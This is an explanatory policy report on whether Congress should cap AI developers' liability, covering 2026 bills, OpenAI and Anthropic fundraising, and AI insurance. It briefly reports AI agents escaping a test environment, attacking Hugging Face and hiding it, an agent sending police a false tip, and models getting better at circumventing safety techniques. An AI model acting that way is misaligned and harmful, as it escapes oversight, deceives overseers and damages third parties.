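A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which became public in October 2026, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). The definition determines when the government may step in, and the $1 billion figure is not a cap on liability. The draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model, according to Tom's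 Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

The threshold applies to harm that a model might do, while a liability cap limits what a developer owes for harm that has happened. Suppose the government believes that a new model could cause a $5 billion cyberattack. The Commerce Department could consider blocking the model because the possible damage is above $1 billion. If the developer released it and the attack took place, a court that found the developer liable could still order it to pay the full $5 billion. With a $1 billion liability cap, the developer would owe $4 billion less.

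A model that could do at most $400 million of damage would fall below the threshold for property damage, so the Commerce Department could not block it on that ground. But the developer could still owe all $400 million if the damage occurred.

### The push for more liability in autumn 2026

By October 2026, the Trump administration was presenting lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agreed that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

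Relying on liability to avoid new rules is hard to combine with a low cap. The Supreme Court could answer fears of careless reactor operators by pointing to strict licensing, but an administration that did not want new rules could not give the same answer.

Existing law may not be strong enough to do what the administration wants. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who must pay for damage by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) or how careful their developers must be. An agent's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the customer who gave it instructions, so each can blame the other. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an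 agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable.

Several incidents had made the question urgent. In the best known, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, tried to steal data and hid what they had done. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were never processed and the police system marked the tip as spam, according to Kahn (2026), *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. The White House's new AI task force then told developers to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm.

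Members of Congress responded with proposals that differ in how much a claimant would have to prove. At the end of September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to create civil and criminal liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place, and an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The developer standard is close to ordinary negligence, so a careful developer would have a defence.

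Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further with the CLAIM Act, the House draft from October. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers strictly liable for harm.

The negotiations most likely to produce a broad Senate bill involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposed duty of care would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that developers might also have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. That could help claimants, who otherwise have to find out for themselves what a developer did. But the plan would also override state AI laws, and if the override extended to state tort law, it could remove more liability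 than the new duty added. Stan reported that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

Earlier drafts would also have increased liability. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would cover any lawsuit filed after the bill became law, regardless of when the harm occurred. This would matter to investors because a developer could owe damages for models it had built and financed under the old rules.

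Outside Congress, the main argument was about strict liability. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would impose it on developers of the most powerful systems when those systems cause catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI cyberattack kills or seriously injures someone (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

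Supporters of strict liability want to move the cost of accidents from the public to the companies that profit from AI, according to The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). A cap moves the largest losses back to the public, but strict liability and a cap can be combined, as they are in Trout's proposal and in the nuclear scheme. If Congress wanted strict liability, it could offer developers a cap in exchange for accepting it.

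Kahn objects that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't supervise its users or charge them for the risk, so it might stop publishing. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to do the customers' work itself. A cap would not solve either problem unless it was low enough to make the liability unimportant.

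At the September hearing, Republican senators raised a different worry, that the United States might fall behind China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Rick Scott and Joni Ernst making this argument against holding back AI development. Their argument is the closest the autumn debate came to the old nuclear case, because it treats the industry's growth as a national interest. But it supports a cap only if the prospect of unlimited damages would make American developers raise or spend less money.

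## Does the capital AI firms have raised show that no cap is needed?

Between April and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lined up about $280 billion of new capital with no cap on their liability. This is good evidence that the largest developers can attract investors under current law. It is weaker evidence that those investors have weighed the risk of a catastrophe, because they may not expect to pay for one. It is also a poor guide to how small developers would fare or what would happen if Congress made liability stricter.

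### The money raised in 2026

OpenAI completed a $122 billion private funding round by 1 April, at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

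Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) puts the company's value after that round at $965 billion.

Anthropic then sold shares to the public for the first time. In the United States, a company must first file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, that describes its finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. By 17 November the company hoped to get $70 to $78 a share, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic itself was selling about 97% of the shares and earlier investors were selling the rest, so nearly all the money would go to the business. The final price was $83, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised $81.3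 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls it the largest first offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 19 November, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. The following week they dropped as low as $73.85. On 30 November they closed at $106.45, up 15.9% in a day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

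OpenAI's autumn fundraising went less smoothly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a public offering in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*, so the company sought $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reports differ on how much it raised. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave the figure as $15 billion, citing CNBC. Three weeks later, Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, put the total at about $11 billion and said that OpenAI had extended the round. Pritchard attributes the delay to the valuation, which investors could now check against Anthropic's published accounts.

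| Date in 2026 | Developer | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 April | OpenAI | $122 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional | $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November | Anthropic (public offering) | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Still open on 2 December | OpenAI | $11 billion to $15 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

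The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, before any proceeds from its public offering. But by early November it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and an operating loss of $567 million.

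OpenAI had commitments of about $600 billion up to 2030 and revenue of roughly $13 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026). Both firms need very fast revenue growth, continued investment, or both. A cap could therefore matter to them later, even though they have raised capital without one so far.

### What Anthropic told its investors

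Anthropic warned prospective investors about the dangers of its technology. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It doubted that insurers could cover the worst incidents.

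Anthropic also listed lawsuits among the risks in its IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the company even warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He describes investors as eager to invest despite the warnings.

Companies include warnings of this kind partly to protect themselves. A shareholder who loses money can't easily accuse a company of concealing a risk that it described at length. Prospectuses therefore list remote dangers alongside likely ones, and experienced investors discount such warnings. Mowshowitz thought this prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

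Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor could take that estimate seriously and still buy AI stock, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. A liability cap would not help shareholders in that case, since there would be no claimants or courts. A cap matters for smaller accidents that do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and leave survivors able to sue.

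### The 1957 utility and the 2026 developer

A cap made sense to an electric utility in 1957 because an accident could cost more than the company was worth, little insurance was available, the expected return was modest, and a coal plant offered the same return without the risk. AI developers differ from that utility on every point except insurance.

The hypothetical utility faced a possible loss of 23 times its value. Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion is more than the cost of the hypothetical $1 trillion accident used earlier to test Trout's proposal. But most of that value is expected future profit, which could vanish if customers left after a disaster. The $131 billion in cash is more certain, but an accident costing several hundred billion dollars would exceed it. The largest developers could therefore face a loss greater than their worth, but only from a much bigger accident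 than the one that could have ruined a utility. Smaller developers are more exposed. Rolfes lists SSI, a research start-up with no revenue, at $32 billion.

AI investors also have no equivalent of the coal plant. People who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 and held them until 30 November gained 28% in less than two weeks, after being down as much as 11%. Regulated utilities don't offer that combination of risk and return. Chip and cloud companies are a safer way to profit from AI, but two of them, Nvidia and Amazon, bought shares in OpenAI.

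Amazon bought shares in a separate company, so it can lose only its stake in OpenAI, whereas the 1957 utility also risked its coal plants and power lines. SpaceX is a closer match because it merged with the AI developer xAI. Rolfes values xAI at $250 billion out of about $1.25 trillion for the combined company, or a fifth, while the reactor would have made up a sixth of the utility. Investors still bought SpaceX shares in June, even though they could in principle lose the rocket business to pay for an AI accident. This is better evidence against the need for a cap than Anthropic's own record, although company law would normally protect the rocket business from xAI's debts if SpaceX keeps xAI in a separate subsidiary.

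AI suppliers have also behaved differently from nuclear suppliers. In the 1970s, equipment makers said they would leave the nuclear business if the Price-Anderson Act lapsed, and work under General Electric's reactor contracts would have stopped without liability protection. Google has contracted to sell Anthropic $121.3 billion of cloud computing, though no statute protects Google from claims over what Anthropic's models do. Neither of the reported conditions on Amazon's $35 billion concerns liability.

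That leaves the expected return. The utility's regulator allowed it 6%, while Rolfes assumes that Anthropic's shareholders want 12% a year. He calculates that a $965 billion valuation makes sense only if annual revenue grows from about $50 billion to between $345 billion and $450 billion by 2030. His estimates of the company's fair value range from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, depending mainly on profit margins and growth. Investors who accept that much uncertainty about the ordinary business may not care much about liability, but whether they should depends on how likely a ruinous judgment is.

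### What a cap would save shareholders

Suppose a developer worth $965 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident for which it owes more in damages than the whole firm is worth. Its shareholders can lose only their stake, so their expected loss from such an accident is about $0.97 billion a year, or 0.1% of the firm's value.

Suppose Congress caps the firm's liability at $200 billion, and the same accident does the business no other harm. It would then cost shareholders $200 billion, or $0.2 billion a year on average. The cap saves them about $0.77 billion a year, which is 0.08% of the firm's value. Investors who wanted a 12% return without the cap would accept about 11.92% with it.

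If the yearly chance is 1%, every figure is ten times larger. Uncapped liability costs shareholders $9.65 billion a year and capped liability $2 billion, so a cap lowers the required return by about 0.8 percentage points, from 12% to 11.2%.

| Yearly chance of damages above the firm's value | Average yearly cost without a cap | Average yearly cost with a $200 billion cap | Fall in required return |
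|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.97 billion | $0.20 billion | 0.08 points |
| 1% | $9.65 billion | $2.00 billion | 0.8 points |

If these savings grow by 3% a year, then at Rolfes's 12% return the cap would add about $8.5 billion to the firm's value in the low-risk case (0.9% of $965 billion) and $85 billion in the high-risk case (9%). A firm raising $65 billion could then have raised about $0.6 billion more for the same number of shares in the low-risk case, and $5.7 billion more in the high-risk case.

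The low-risk saving is too small to decide whether anyone invests, since even complete immunity from lawsuits would lower the required return by only 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin would have used up a tenth of the hypothetical utility's earnings from its reactor, but it uses up less than a hundredth of the return that the AI developer's shareholders want. The high-risk saving is large enough for a finance director to fight for, but small compared with the range of Rolfes's valuations.

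The example counts only damages above $965 billion, but a cap would also help with accidents that caused damages between $200 billion and that figure. A further 0.5% yearly chance of owing $500 billion, for instance, would add about 0.16 points to the cap's benefit. The example also assumes investors care only about average losses. They would probably want extra compensation for a loss that came when all their other AI shares were falling. If they counted such a loss at three times its average cost, the low-risk saving would rise from 0.08 to 0.24 points.

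The remaining assumption overstates the cap's value. An accident big enough to cause $965 billion in damages would probably drive away customers, and the government might order the developer to shut down its models. Shareholders would bear those losses whatever the courts decided, so a cap could protect only the company's remaining value.

| Share of the firm's value that the accident destroys before any lawsuit | Value left for shareholders | Amount a $200 billion cap saves them | Fall in required return at a 0.1% chance | Fall at a 1% chance |
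|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $965 billion | $765 billion | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | $482 billion | $282 billion | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |
| 80% | $193 billion | nothing | none | none |

In the bottom row, the firm is already worth less than the cap, so claimants could take everything with or without it. The cap is worth most to shareholders when an accident badly hurts other people but leaves the developer's business intact. A cyberattack on strangers by a customer using the model might do that, but a disaster caused by a model that escaped from its developer would probably damage the business too.

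### Reasons investors might not be pricing the risk

Investors may have judged the danger small and accepted it, or they may have bought the shares for reasons unrelated to the odds of an accident. What the fundraising shows about the need for a cap depends on which explanation is right.

Some investors may ignore the tail risk. Fund managers whose employers judge them on each year's results have little reason to study an event that will probably not happen while they hold the job. If this is common, developers would not need a cap to raise capital for now, and a cap would not bring in more money, because investors would not be responding to the risk it removed. But after a first large accident, investors might overestimate the danger and refuse to fund any developer, and a company with $895.4 billion of computing commitments would struggle to wait until they were willing to invest again.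 If investors have been ignoring the risk, the capital raised so far does not show that the industry could raise money after a disaster.

Shareholders' limited liability is a stronger explanation. It supports the claim that developers don't need a cap, since company law already gives investors much of what they would want from one. But it also narrows that claim, because fundraising shows only that investors will risk losing their stakes. Losses beyond the company's assets fall on other people, and no investor has agreed to pay for them.

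Investors might also expect the government to rescue a developer it considered too important to fail. An investor who saw a 50% chance that taxpayers would pay the damages, without shareholders losing their stakes, would count only half of the liability cost in the example. The capital raised would then show that AI developers can attract investors without a statutory cap, but not that they can do so without public protection. Anthropic's investors may not be relying on such a rescue. The company was in court against the Pentagon when it sold its shares, and Nolan reports that its prospectus listed nationalization among the political risks. If the government nationalized a failing developer, it might pay the victims and leave shareholders with nothing.

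AI investors could also be assuming that a cap will be enacted before any large claim is made. Companies kept investing in reactors in 1956, apparently because they expected similar protection from Congress. For AI investors, that would have been an odd assumption in the autumn of 2026, when both parties were proposing to make developers easier to sue.

Finally, investors may expect courts to find developers not liable, which is a reasonable view under current tort law. Suppose investors think a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, but that a court would make the developer pay for it only one time in ten. Uncapped liability would then cost them about 0.1% of the firm's value a year. If Congress imposed strict liability and courts always made the developer pay, the cost would rise to 1%.

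The most serious gap in the argument from fundraising is that investors supplied the money under weak and uncertain liability, so their behaviour can't show what they would do under the strict liability that some senators and campaigners want. The example suggests that most would stay. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the same change in the law would raise the yearly cost from 0.01% to 0.1%, which few investors would notice. They would notice an increase of a full percentage point, but it would deter them only if it outweighed the prospect of very fast growth. Defenders of a cap can still reasonably say that nobody has tested how investors would respond to strict liability.

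### Whether a cap would bring in more money, and to whom

A cap might increase investment even if developers don't need one. A firm that raised $65 billion might have raised $70 billion on better terms if its liability had been capped. Fundraising totals are mainly evidence about whether a cap is necessary, rather than whether it would help.

A cap would probably help Anthropic only a little. The company had most of its money in the bank, so a shortage of capital was not holding it back in October. But it was paying extra for computing. Rijo quotes its explanation that the third-quarter loss came mainly from two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts that cost much more than long-term ones. Cheaper capital could help pay for that computing, but it would not create more data centres in the same quarter.

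OpenAI would have benefited more from a higher valuation in late 2026. If the low-risk figures apply to it, a $200 billion cap would have raised its $1.25 trillion valuation by about 1%, or more than $10 billion. An investor who doubted the valuation probably thought it was more than 1% too high. OpenAI had also cut its planned spending on computing from about $1.4 trillion over eight years to $600 billion by 2030, but The Irish Times linked this to the collapse of a proposed $100 billion investment by Nvidia.

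Small developers could be in a different position, because a much smaller accident would ruin them. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion and a developer worth $965 billion each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The accident would cost the large developer's shareholders $5 billion, which averages $50 million a year, or about 0.005% of the firm's value. It would cost the start-up's shareholders their entire $2 billion, which averages $20 million a year, or 1% of the firm's value. Relative to company value, the risk costs the start-up about 200 times as much.

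The success of Anthropic and OpenAI in raising money is therefore little evidence that a start-up could do the same. But a $200 billion cap would not help the start-up, since it is 100 times what the owners could lose. To protect them, the cap would have to be below $2 billion. A $500 million cap would cut their yearly cost from 1% to 0.25%, but the victims of the $5 billion accident would recover at most a tenth of their losses.

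It is hard to tell how much this deters investors in small developers. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail for ordinary reasons, so an extra 1% a year may not change their minds. SSI did attract investors, but companies that never found backers leave no funding rounds to study, and Rolfes's comparison includes only developers that succeeded. A better test would be to ask venture firms which AI companies they turned down and whether liability was the reason.

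### Have liability bills affected share prices or funding?

The most direct evidence would be a fall in developers' share prices when Congress moved towards stricter liability. Economists look for this with an event study, which compares a company's share price just after a piece of news with the price expected from how the rest of the market moved. The news has to be a surprise, because share prices already reflect what investors expected.

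There appears to be no published study of this kind on AI liability bills, and one would have been hard to do. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the autumn's main liability proposals were public. OpenAI is still private, so its valuation changes only when it raises money. Google's shares have traded throughout, but they also move with its advertising and cloud businesses.

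The expected effect is also small compared with ordinary price changes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and a strict liability bill would take developers from owing nothing for one to owing everything they are worth. On the same assumptions about returns and growth, passing the bill would lower a firm's value by about 1.1%. If investors gave the bill a 20% chance of passing, its announcement should lower the share price by about 0.2%. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the announcement would lower the price by only about 2%. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, so a 2% movement could easily go unnoticed.

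The timing of the fundraising is a cruder test of whether investors fear liability. OpenAI finished its $122 billion round soon after the draft Trump America AI Act appeared in March. Anthropic priced its shares about two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and still sold them above the planned range. If investors had feared stricter liability as much as the nuclear industry said it feared unlimited liability in 1957, the offering should have gone worse.

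But the buyers may have thought that the bills would fail, or that good news about revenue mattered more. Later changes in the share price are also hard to interpret. AiSeek links the drop in Anthropic's shares in late November to a wider fall in technology stocks, and says that the rebound coincided with a debate about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. Investors' reaction to liability would be easier to measure if Congress unexpectedly passed or abandoned a strict liability bill while the shares were trading.

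## How far are frontier AI firms insured without a cap?

Frontier AI developers buy liability insurance without a statutory cap on their liability, but the insurance would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks. Nuclear utilities were in a similar position in 1957, when insurers offered $60 million of cover against a worst case of $7 billion. A cap would probably not increase AI developers' cover much, because most of insurers' reasons for limiting it would remain.

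### What the developers' insurance would pay

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents, according to the prospectus passage quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The company added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Capacity is the capital that insurers are willing to put at risk.

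Anthropic had already run into the limits of its insurance before it gave this warning. In September 2025 a judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued over copyright. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, insurance did not pay the full amount. Anthropic could afford the difference, since the whole settlement was about 1% of the $131 billion it had on hand a year later.

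Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no maximum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If 1,000 customers each owed $3 million because a model had copied protected work, a developer that had indemnified them without a cap would owe $3 billion. A statutory cap on tort damages might not limit that debt, because the developer took it on by contract.

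For most other kinds of harm, contracts protect the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen says Anthropic's terms are comparable. A customer that paid $2 million in that period and lost $50 million could recover at most $2 million.

But people outside the contract have not agreed to any limit. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and Allen reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed. A developer's exposure to catastrophe comes mostly from claims by outsiders, and its insurance matters most for those claims.

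The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from an October 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. According to a Reuters summary of that report (Dey, 2025), OpenAI obtained the cover for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. Reuters could not verify the report, and one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. OpenAI may also have cover under ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks, so $300 million may not be its total insurance.

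The table shows how much of each loss $300 million would cover if the policy applied to all of the damage. The estimate for NotPetya, a cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, comes from *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

| Loss | Size | Share that $300 million would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
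| NotPetya | about $10 billion | 3% |
| Hypothetical AI accident equal to Trout's example of a cap | $200 billion | 0.15% |
| Hypothetical trillion-dollar AI accident | $1 trillion | 0.03% |

A developer with $300 million of insurance would be uninsured for more than 99% of any loss above $30 billion, much as a nuclear utility was in 1957 for the worst reactor accident.

### Paying claims from their own money

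The October 2025 report also said that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, possibly in a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. OpenAI has since confirmed its interest by advertising for someone to "establish and lead" its insurance function and assess whether a captive is feasible (*Head of Insurance and Risk Management*). That suggests the company was still deciding at the time.

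A captive reserves money for claims and can bring tax benefits, but it does not by itself transfer risk outside the company. If OpenAI put $2 billion into a captive and then owed $5 billion, the captive would pay $2 billion of OpenAI's own money, and OpenAI would have to find the other $3 billion. The captive would transfer risk only if it bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and reinsurers have the same doubts about AI.

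Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives (insurers they own) for cyber and social media claims, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Trout expects that if insurers exclude catastrophes, large AI developers will do the same, while smaller rivals will have to go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums. Start-ups are therefore the AI firms most like the 1957 utility. A large accident would ruin them, and they have little money to insure themselves.

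### Insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Until recently, many businesses had some insurance against AI accidents because their policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they dislike it because they have charged nothing for the risk. S&P Global reported that traditional insurers were becoming concerned as they paid such claims. According to Allen, a July 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover.

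In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. On 10 July ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

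Insurers generally have to file AI exclusions with state regulators. More than 60 property and casualty insurers did so in 2026, and Allen reports that regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Customers may still have cover after approval, because an insurer can choose not to use its exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is among the broadest. It bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a person could trigger it merely by alleging in a lawsuit that AI was involved.

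Other insurers still cover AI losses but pay only a small fraction of the policy's normal limit. The law firm Fenwick found the broadest new exclusions in policies that protect directors and employers, while cyber policies remained the most reliable source of AI cover.

Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk, and some policies, such as employment insurance, aren't meant to cover risks like data breaches. But the table dates from October 2025, when general liability policies still covered injury and property damage from faulty AI. Insurers can now use the ISO exclusion to remove that cover.

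A few specialist insurers are selling explicit AI cover instead. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and the start-up Testudo sells a policy that covers businesses if their generative AI causes harm. Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Allen puts the highest limits on these new products at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is at most a sixth of OpenAI's reported cover.

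### Does the retreat slow the adoption of AI?

Allen argues that if a company can't insure an activity, many managers will treat it almost as if the law prohibited it. He finds this ironic because Washington has avoided regulating AI in order to help the industry, and the resulting lack of agreed safety standards has left insurers unable to tell careful businesses from careless ones. He compares them to fire insurers who don't know whether brick burns less easily than wood.

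His evidence for demand is good. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But businesses that want this cover may still use AI without it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, while insurers were filing their exclusions, so the filings had not stopped businesses from buying AI. The exclusions could still deter them later, since Allen expects the next round of policy renewals to be the first in which exclusions are normal.

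A lack of insurance can delay investment when lenders require it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited what they would pay. Trout recounts that major construction projects then stalled because bank loans often required terrorism cover. An AI developer that borrowed to build data centres could face a similar problem if its lenders began to require AI insurance.

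Allen proposes four federal interventions. They include:

- a scheme for approving AI products, modelled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism technology
- federal reinsurance for catastrophic AI losses above an amount that the insurance industry would bear, modelled on the terrorism programme that followed the 2001 attacks
- federal coordination of data on AI incidents.

He also wants governance standards and testing that would let a business prove to an insurer that it manages its AI risks well.

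The SAFETY Act model comes closest to a liability cap. Under that law, the seller of an approved product owes no more than the insurance the government requires it to carry. If Congress copied that rule for AI, liability for approved AI products would be capped. But Allen's main concern is the businesses that use AI, and he objects that developers' contracts already shift risk onto them. A cap that protected only developers could shift more risk onto those businesses.

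### Every policy already has a limit

Each policy already sets the limit insurers need on what they pay. If a developer with a $100 million policy causes $5 billion of damage, the insurer pays $100 million whether the law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, at $200 billion or not at all. Courts can make an insurer pay more if it unreasonably refuses to settle, which it can avoid by settling.

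A cap can make a firm look better insured without adding any insurance. If a developer with $300 million of cover owes $5 billion in damages, its insurance pays 6% of that. A $1 billion cap raises the share to 30%, but only because victims can claim $4 billion less. The insurance still pays $300 million.

Instead, a cap would have to help by making insurers willing to offer larger policies. Whether it could depends on why they refuse to do so now.

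### Too little experience to set a price

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of such records the core difficulty in insuring AI. The losses so far also vary enormously. Allen's examples of false or faked AI content range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot made a mistake to the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake scam.

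Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the market's success, thinks people make too much of the missing data, because every new technology lacks a loss record and insurers can cheaply test an AI system by attacking it, which they could never do with a reactor. He notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the estimate in a government study was once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right.

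He worries more about how quickly AI changes. An insurer that tests a model in January may be covering a much more capable one by June. Developers also know far more about their systems than insurers do. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to Allen.

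A cap would not solve these problems. It would limit what a developer could owe, but insurers still wouldn't know how often accidents will happen, and the policy limit already caps what they could pay. Incident reports and access to models for testing would help more, and Congress could require both without limiting anyone's liability.

### One failure can hit thousands of policyholders

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because premiums from the many who have no accident can then cover the losses of the few who do. Thousands of companies now build their products on the same few AI models, and one fault could harm them all at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

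A hypothetical insurer sells 1,000 businesses a policy with a $25 million limit, and each business has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up its whole policy. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in an average year and more than 20 claims in fewer than two years out of 1,000. If every loss comes from the same faulty model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 claims in the other.

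| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $250 million | $250 million |
| Capital needed for a very bad year | $500 million | $25 billion |
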